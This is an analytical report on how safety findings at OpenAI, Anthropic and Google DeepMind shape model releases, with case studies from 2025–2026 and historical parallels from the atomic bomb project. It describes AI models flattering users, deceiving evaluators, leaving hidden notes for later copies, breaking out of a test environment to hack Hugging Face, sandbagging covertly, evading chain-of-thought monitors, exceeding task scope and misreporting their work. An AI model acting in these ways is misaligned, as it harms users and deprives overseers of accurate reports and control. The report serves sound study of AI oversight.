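Accounts differ on who prepares the evidence for release decisions at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and adds OpenAI's denial. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, she can still combine their findings, but unwelcome results also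 have to pass through her alone.

### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind gives committees the power of approval. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Staff run early-warning tests with alert thresholds below these levels, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

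The February 2025 version named three bodies that might approve such a plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Before a general release, an appropriate governance body also had to accept the safety case for each critical level the model had reached. On paper, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because DeepMind's reviewers approve the case, while OpenAI's advise on it.

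But the councils are not made up of the staff who test the models. DeepMind has said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads its AGI Safety Council and that its chief operating officer co-chairs its Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework did not specify which body would handle a particular model or name an executive to settle disputes between them.

In September 2025 Google extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach critical levels for AI research. It also shares some of the other labs' doubts about acting alone, and has written that one company's security measures are much less valuable if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

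| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safety staff | Test, draft and criticise | Test and draft | Test and prepare the safety case |
| Required consent | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A governance body, if the model reaches a critical level |
| Higher authority | Board and trustees, who must approve if the case relies on marginal risk | Board, which can reverse the decision | Not specified in the framework |
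| Use inside the company | Covered, mostly through later reports | Covered for important agents and some dangerous abilities | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach critical levels for AI research |

### Staff who own shares

Labs commonly pay staff partly in shares or similar rights. In October 2025, according to Reuters, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Google's employees receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell on the stock market.

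An evaluator who holds $3 million of shares in a lab would lose $120,000 if a long delay to its next model lowered the company's value by 4 per cent. This gives the evaluator a reason not to recommend the delay. That incentive could be stronger before a stock-market listing, when staff expect to be able to sell. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But a shareholder's financial loss is limited to the value of the shares, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

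Under Anthropic's policy, outside organisations that review a Risk Report, and the individuals involved, cannot have a financial interest in the company. They also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The policy sets no such conditions for the employees who draft the report or the two executives who approve it. No study shows how much owning shares influences safety recommendations at AI labs.

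### What outside evaluators see

Outside evaluators have fewer financial ties to a lab but depend on it for access. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and two other groups had worked on safety testing, and that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5, including tests for deception and for the ability to work unaided for long periods. These evaluators could find a problem in time to affect the release. However, OpenAI decides whether a model warrants outside testing and who does it, much as factories in Gujarat used to choose their own auditors.

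METR's work with Anthropic shows how much a company can share. In a 2025 pilot, METR received a complete report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the company (METR, 2025). METR also interviewed key staff and saw a draft critique by the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety arguments. The draft showed METR what Anthropic's own sceptics thought before the company settled on its public position.

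For METR's later review of the risks from automated research, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR published the original and updated versions of its review in May 2026, three months after the report's date.

The importance of timing is clearer in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the report in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its assessment on 12 March. By then Anthropic had given METR a revised version, which METR also reviewed. Outside reviewers could still influence the report, but customers already had the model.

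The current rules for Risk Reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment, within a week of giving it to the board and trustees. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, but has not committed to this.

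Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed therefore helps determine whether an outside review is required. The trustees can request a review at any time but had not done so for the August report. Zvi (2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they should at least request one next time.

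METR has also assessed whole companies instead of individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, labs including Google gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment therefore covered internal use, which tests before a public release can miss. In return, METR could disclose only the confidential information that the companies approved, so readers cannot tell what the companies held back.

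In November 2026, OpenAI began to bring outside evaluators into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The evaluators work on site in a secure environment, with protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. They have the same advantage in access and the same risk of capture as a wartime ORS, but they belong to outside organisations.

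### What the law adds

California and the European Union have given parts of these frameworks legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

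Under the law, each company writes its own safety framework, and no outside standard sets how safe a model must be. The company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks the framework, which is 0.0002 per cent of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Lawyers inside a lab may still take a breach seriously, which gives alignment staff an ally they did not have when the framework was purely voluntary. But the penalty also encourages companies to commit to less in their frameworks.

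In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and identified it as the document that satisfies California's law. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. The California attorney general might therefore find it easier to enforce the compliance documents than the labs' more detailed voluntary promises, such as the Anthropic trustees' right to approve outside reviewers.

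The law has also widened what OpenAI assesses. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework focuses on harms that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the European code lists as a risk, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. The legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might evade the company's oversight.

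The European code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

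The Act has much larger penalties than California's law. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. That is closer to hold power than anything the labs give their alignment staff, but the Commission does not approve models before release, and withdrawing a model would not undo any harm it had already caused.

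## Release decisions that safety findings changed or failed to change

Findings by alignment staff at the leading AI labs have changed several releases since 2025. Usually the lab added safeguards or limited who could use the model. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and cancelled a release, but seven weeks later it released a newer model that had some faults of the same kind.

The labs wrote most of the record of these decisions themselves. They usually publish what their tests found, but seldom say who received a warning, who argued against it or what the plan had been beforehand. A lab's admission that it ignored a warning is therefore easier to believe than a claim that it acted on one, because the admission makes the lab look worse.

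### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In training the update, OpenAI had counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings towards the model's reward. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The updated model praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse.

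The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no score to support this because OpenAI did not test for flattery before a launch. The company considered their doubts and launched anyway. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

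Users complained within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The people who decided on the release had received the testers' warning beforehand, but they reversed the decision only in response to public complaints.

It is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was. If testers often find an update slightly odd and most such updates turn out harmless, a company cannot hold back every one. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers could not quantify their concern.

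OpenAI then changed its launch rules to give such doubts more weight, though executives still decided whether to launch. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for flattery and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

### Claude Opus 4

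Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, along with a system card, the report on a model's tests that labs publish at launch. Anthropic had given an early version to Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people. In Apollo's tests, a model receives a goal and is put in a situation where deception would help achieve it. The early version deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against using it internally or releasing it to customers. For example, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

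Anthropic's staff had found that this version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily, partly because they had accidentally left out a set of training examples. In many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which would have brought this fault out. Anthropic corrected the training and reported that the final model was about as deceptive as other models already in use. It acknowledged that the fault did not explain everything Apollo had seen.

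Anthropic never released the early version to customers, which was consistent with Apollo's advice, but the advice may not have changed that decision. Labs train many intermediate versions that they never mean to sell, and nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to release this one. Its own staff had also noticed the excessive obedience, so Anthropic may have fixed it even without Apollo's findings, though they may have made the repair more urgent. Anthropic relied on its own tests to conclude that the final model was better.

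Tests of the same model's knowledge of weapons had a clearer effect. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Staff could neither show nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so Anthropic applied them as a precaution. They included filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

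Anthropic treated the staff's uncertainty about whether the model was dangerous as enough reason to add safeguards, and did not require them to prove that it was. The safeguards were also easy to agree to, because Anthropic had been preparing them for months and could add them without giving up the release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Staff had found that the model was exceptionally good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. It found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

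Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The decision-makers acted on the findings anyway, which suggests that they took the danger seriously, but no rule would have stopped them from choosing differently.

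A limited release also had commercial advantages. The model was expensive to run, Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. These advantages may have made it easier to limit the release, but they are no reason to doubt the flaws, which the software's developers could check for themselves.

Alignment concerns had a separate and smaller effect. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let employees widely use an early version of the model. The delay was short and left little time to find behaviour that appears only in long tasks. But the review took place before the model had broad access to the company's own systems, where a misaligned model could do damage even if it was never released to customers.

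### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely restart.

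A second concern came from tests of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Astra did so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, according to an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. At that level OpenAI's rules apply during development too, so the finding mattered well before the release decision. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's development. It put the model under its strictest security rules and began monitoring every use of it with tools.

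Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. Many Astra projects also remained stopped until they could meet the new security standard, with safety and alignment projects due to move first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

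The new monitoring system gives staff something close to the power to pause training and testing. If it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Doubt is therefore enough to stop a run, whereas it was not enough to stop the Challenger launch the night before. However, safety staff share this authority with researchers who may want the run to continue, and it does not cover the release of a finished model.

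OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). He also said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026). The pause was too short to test Anthropic's argument that a careful lab may make everyone less safe by stopping alone.

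### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. Altman said meeting the safety and alignment standards had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before August, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

By then staff had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The August warning had therefore been right, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI gave only a few partners access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported two days before the launch. The general version could review code and repair flaws but refused to write working demonstrations of an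 attack.

Astra's alignment results were mostly better than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used what it had learned from the July attack to build a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they attacked targets outside those allowed. Without the safeguards used in the public product, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

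The fall from 48 per cent to zero is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size, but it does not show that the model never oversteps. A model that oversteps 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without overstepping. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is better evidence that the company fixed that failure than that Astra would behave well in unfamiliar situations.

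Staff also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it could avoid detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

These findings make the drop in flags harder to interpret. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

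flags = acts of misbehaviour × share that the monitor catches

The number of flags alone cannot show how much of Astra's improvement over Sol was real, because the count also falls when the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 per cent, giving 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40 per cent. Missed misbehaviour probably does not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI found most of the evasion by telling the model to evade, and the monitors examine actions as well as reasoning.

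OpenAI responded by monitoring all tool use by Astra's customers, at considerable cost, and promising more research. It argued that the model's alignment was the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. That argument relies on alignment tests, and a model that can hide deliberate underperformance might also mislead the people testing it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission in the system card that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

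Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it did not like. His remark is evidence that staff disagreed, but not that executives heard his warning and rejected it. OpenAI did know from its own tests that monitoring had become weaker, and released the model anyway.

After the launch, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations. It noted this in the system card on 22 September and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). Better tests are useful, but outsiders need results from the same version of a test to see whether the next model has improved. OpenAI cancelled the next Astra on 28 September.

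### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because internal tests had shown it did not meet safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

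Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained the decision to *The Wall Street Journal* by saying that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and that, according to other reports, it sometimes went beyond its task without asking and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

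The two faults are worse together. If a coding agent deletes files it was not asked to touch, the user can restore them if the agent reports the deletion, but otherwise may not find out until the files are needed. Users depend more on these reports when an agent does more work without supervision, which was GPT-6.1 Astra's main selling point.

Jain did not name the two evaluations or give the scores. GPT-6 Astra's card included tests of both kinds, such as whether the model respects warnings and whether it tells the user when a search tool is broken, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these were the ones GPT-6.1 failed. Without the scores, outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was slightly worse than its predecessor or much worse. OpenAI did not disclose whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the cancellation or whether Altman had needed persuading.

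No published threshold seems to have required the cancellation, because OpenAI's thresholds cover what a model can do, and Jain's explanation was about how the model behaved. OpenAI's promise after the flattering ChatGPT update fits that explanation better, since it listed deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI has not confirmed that it applied that rule. If it did, the testers it overruled in 2025 helped create the rule it used to stop a much more important model 17 months later.

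After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal*'s report. A base model is the product of the first and usually longest stage of training, before a lab trains it to act as an assistant. OpenAI also kept using the version number, and on 26 October it published safety results for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

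### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, its cancellation made customers wait 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra.

On most alignment tests, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among the system card's main findings. For example, a model might report finishing a program without mentioning that it could not get one of the tests to run. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

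Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at part of it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.1 had problems with both scope and reporting, while GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most agent tests. Leaving out an obstacle may also be less serious than misstating what the model did. But OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's scores or a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was a large improvement on GPT-6.1 or the company had become more willing to accept reporting problems.

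The risks of a misjudgement were also higher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI released to customers at its High level for speeding up AI research, and that it was at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the High rating, but doubted that the safeguards would be enough if they were needed. He also argued that similar alignment scores may mean a lab is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

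One finding did lead to a change before the release. Staff noticed that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI partly compensated by adjusting when the models should refuse high-risk requests. This kind of adjustment is much easier to win than a cancellation because the release can still go ahead.

### Incidents, politics and money

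The August slowdown came in stages that had different causes. OpenAI stopped models from running code right after the July attack, before it had preliminary findings on Astra, and the problem was obvious without a staff report. The extra rules for Astra followed from staff findings. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that these rules came into force when OpenAI decided that the model might be at the Critical level, and that the company told Axios that Astra had not taken part in the attack.

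The attack and the safety findings probably both contributed to the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited both, along with rapid progress in its research, but stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. A company has an obvious reason to prefer that account. OpenAI's monitoring had left out some of the training and testing in which models used tools, and the company closed this gap only after the attack. Staff may have argued for wider monitoring earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

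Political pressure is harder to measure. American lawmakers were calling for action that August, with proposals including an AI Kill Switch Act. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, which is some evidence against a direct order. OpenAI may still have hoped that a voluntary pause would make compulsory rules less likely. By late September, it also had to answer for another of its models getting into an Australian health database. Anthropic's leaders had also called on the industry to slow down, and Altman had publicly agreed.

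OpenAI had financial reasons to keep going. According to Liu, its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic, judging by the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

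Liu reports that sceptics online also saw a commercial motive for the pause. They suggested that it was marketing, or that labs might start using safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Some pointed to recent departures of managers from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's strong results make it unlikely that the slowdown was hiding a failure of that model. Outsiders can't tell whether it was hiding a failure of the largest run, because OpenAI has published no results from it.

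GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that findings by OpenAI's safety staff changed a release. OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October after the tests came back worse, and gave the tests as its reason. Announcing this the day before a developer conference was embarrassing, so publicity is a weak explanation. But the summer's incidents had made another rogue agent far more damaging to OpenAI. Only days before the announcement, the company had announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks with external tools. The same test results might not have stopped a release in June.

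The cancellation also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and OpenAI had released two other new models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. Safety and sales staff also had some of the same reasons to hold back the cancelled model, because an agent that oversteps its task and misreports its work is a poor product for businesses. Their interests had conflicted in April 2025, when users in the trial liked the flattering model and OpenAI released it despite the safety concern.

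| Decision | When the problem came up | Evidence | Formal trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Before release | Testers' impressions, against good scores and user ratings | None | Released, then withdrawn after users complained |
| Claude Opus 4, deception, May 2025 | During development | Apollo's tests of an early version and Anthropic's own findings | None known | Anthropic corrected the training and released a later version |
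| Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | Before release | Trials with and without the model | A threshold that staff could not rule out | Released with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before release | Thousands of flaws in real software | None | Limited to about fifty organisations |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | After the July attack and during Astra's development | The attack and early tests of hacking ability | Possible Critical level, for Astra only | Two-week pause in some training; largest run put on hold |
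| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | Critical hacking ability, better alignment scores, weaker monitoring | Critical level for hacking; none for weaker monitoring | Released with limits on hacking and wider monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Before the planned October release | Worse results on scope and reporting, without published scores | None announced | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Before release | Similar alignment overall, more omissions in reports, weaker monitoring | Critical level for hacking and High for AI research; none known for omissions | Released with stronger safeguards |

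## What open dissent, resignation and disclosure achieve

Three days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety tests, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three of its safety staff. Advisers whose warnings don't change a decision can accept it, take their case to someone else, tell the public or leave. If they do anything but accept it, they may lose the access that made them useful.

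The economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to problems in an organisation into exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving the organisation, and voice means any attempt to change it, from a complaint to a manager to a public protest. Hirschman was puzzled by Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of complaining, and the railway, which could rely on public money, had little reason to improve. But he also thought managers listen more carefully to people who might leave.

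A researcher who leaves an AI lab still has to live with whatever its models do, unlike a customer who escapes an unreliable car's faults by no longer buying it. Hirschman argued that people who can't escape an organization's effects by leaving may stay too long, hoping to prevent something worse. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. The government tolerated some of them as its official doubters, and colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them.

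### The Franck Report

The physicist James Franck joined the American atomic bomb project on condition that he could give someone at the highest level his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. Their report of 11 June argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and set off an arms race. The committee asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

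Franck took the report to Washington the next day with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work. They could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so they left the report with his office. Compton added a note pointing out that it did not consider how many lives the bomb might save, or that the world might not take the danger seriously unless someone used the bomb. There is no good evidence that Stimson read the report.

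It also came late, after the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had recommended on 1 June using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific panel was Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 16 June the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

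The panel had a serious argument against a demonstration. A bomb that failed in front of Japanese observers might have encouraged Japan to fight on, and the Americans would have very few bombs that summer. But Franck's committee was concerned only partly with whether a demonstration would end the war, and mainly with what would happen afterwards. The panel said it had no special competence in political and military problems, yet its answer helped settle one of them. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

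### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had already tried to bypass the project's managers. When he asked to see President Truman in May, the White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unconvinced. In July Szilard wrote a petition to Truman. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the version of 17 July. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

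Szilard sent a copy of the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos. Teller decided not to circulate it after consulting Oppenheimer, who thought scientists should not use their prestige for political purposes. In Chicago, Szilard gave the signed petition to Compton to send through official channels. Compton passed it to the army on 24 July, and the next day the army issued the order to use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, kept the petition until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. People who disagreed with the petition had held it for 15 of the 20 days between its date and the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman, who was in Germany for most of that time, never saw it.

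Compton had also organised a poll of 150 of the Chicago scientists. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular answer, with 46 per cent, was "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Compton told the army that the scientists favoured this option, which sounded close to the existing plan. Some who chose it may have imagined something much milder than the destruction of a city.

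Getting the message to Truman sooner probably would not have changed his decision. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and wrote on 27 June that Japan should have two or three days' warning. He had the access that Szilard lacked, but he also failed to change the decision. The army had listened to Feynman about storing uranium at Oak Ridge because it needed an answer and his advice helped it make the bomb. It had not asked the Chicago scientists whether to use the bomb, and following their advice would have delayed its use.

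Leaving quietly achieved even less. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak in public and Congress had not yet decided who should control atomic energy. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They had many allies by then, so they can take only part of the credit.

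### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over four years. The promise was less generous than it sounds because the amount was fixed while OpenAI was growing quickly. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5 per cent of the total.

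Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the share of computing power it had promised. OpenAI had specified an amount but no schedule, and nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. His criticism may have encouraged OpenAI's board to create its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, but it did not restore the team or secure the promised computing power.

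Another dispute that month had a clearer result. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing. Vox exposed the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised, and within a week OpenAI was releasing former staff from the agreements. The contracts were embarrassing, easy to document and easy to give up, whereas giving up a fifth of the computing power would have left less for products.

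The release also made later criticism possible. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Warnings in the summer and autumn of 2026

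After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. The signatories included 394 people at OpenAI, so managers could not dismiss the letter as the view of a few safety specialists.

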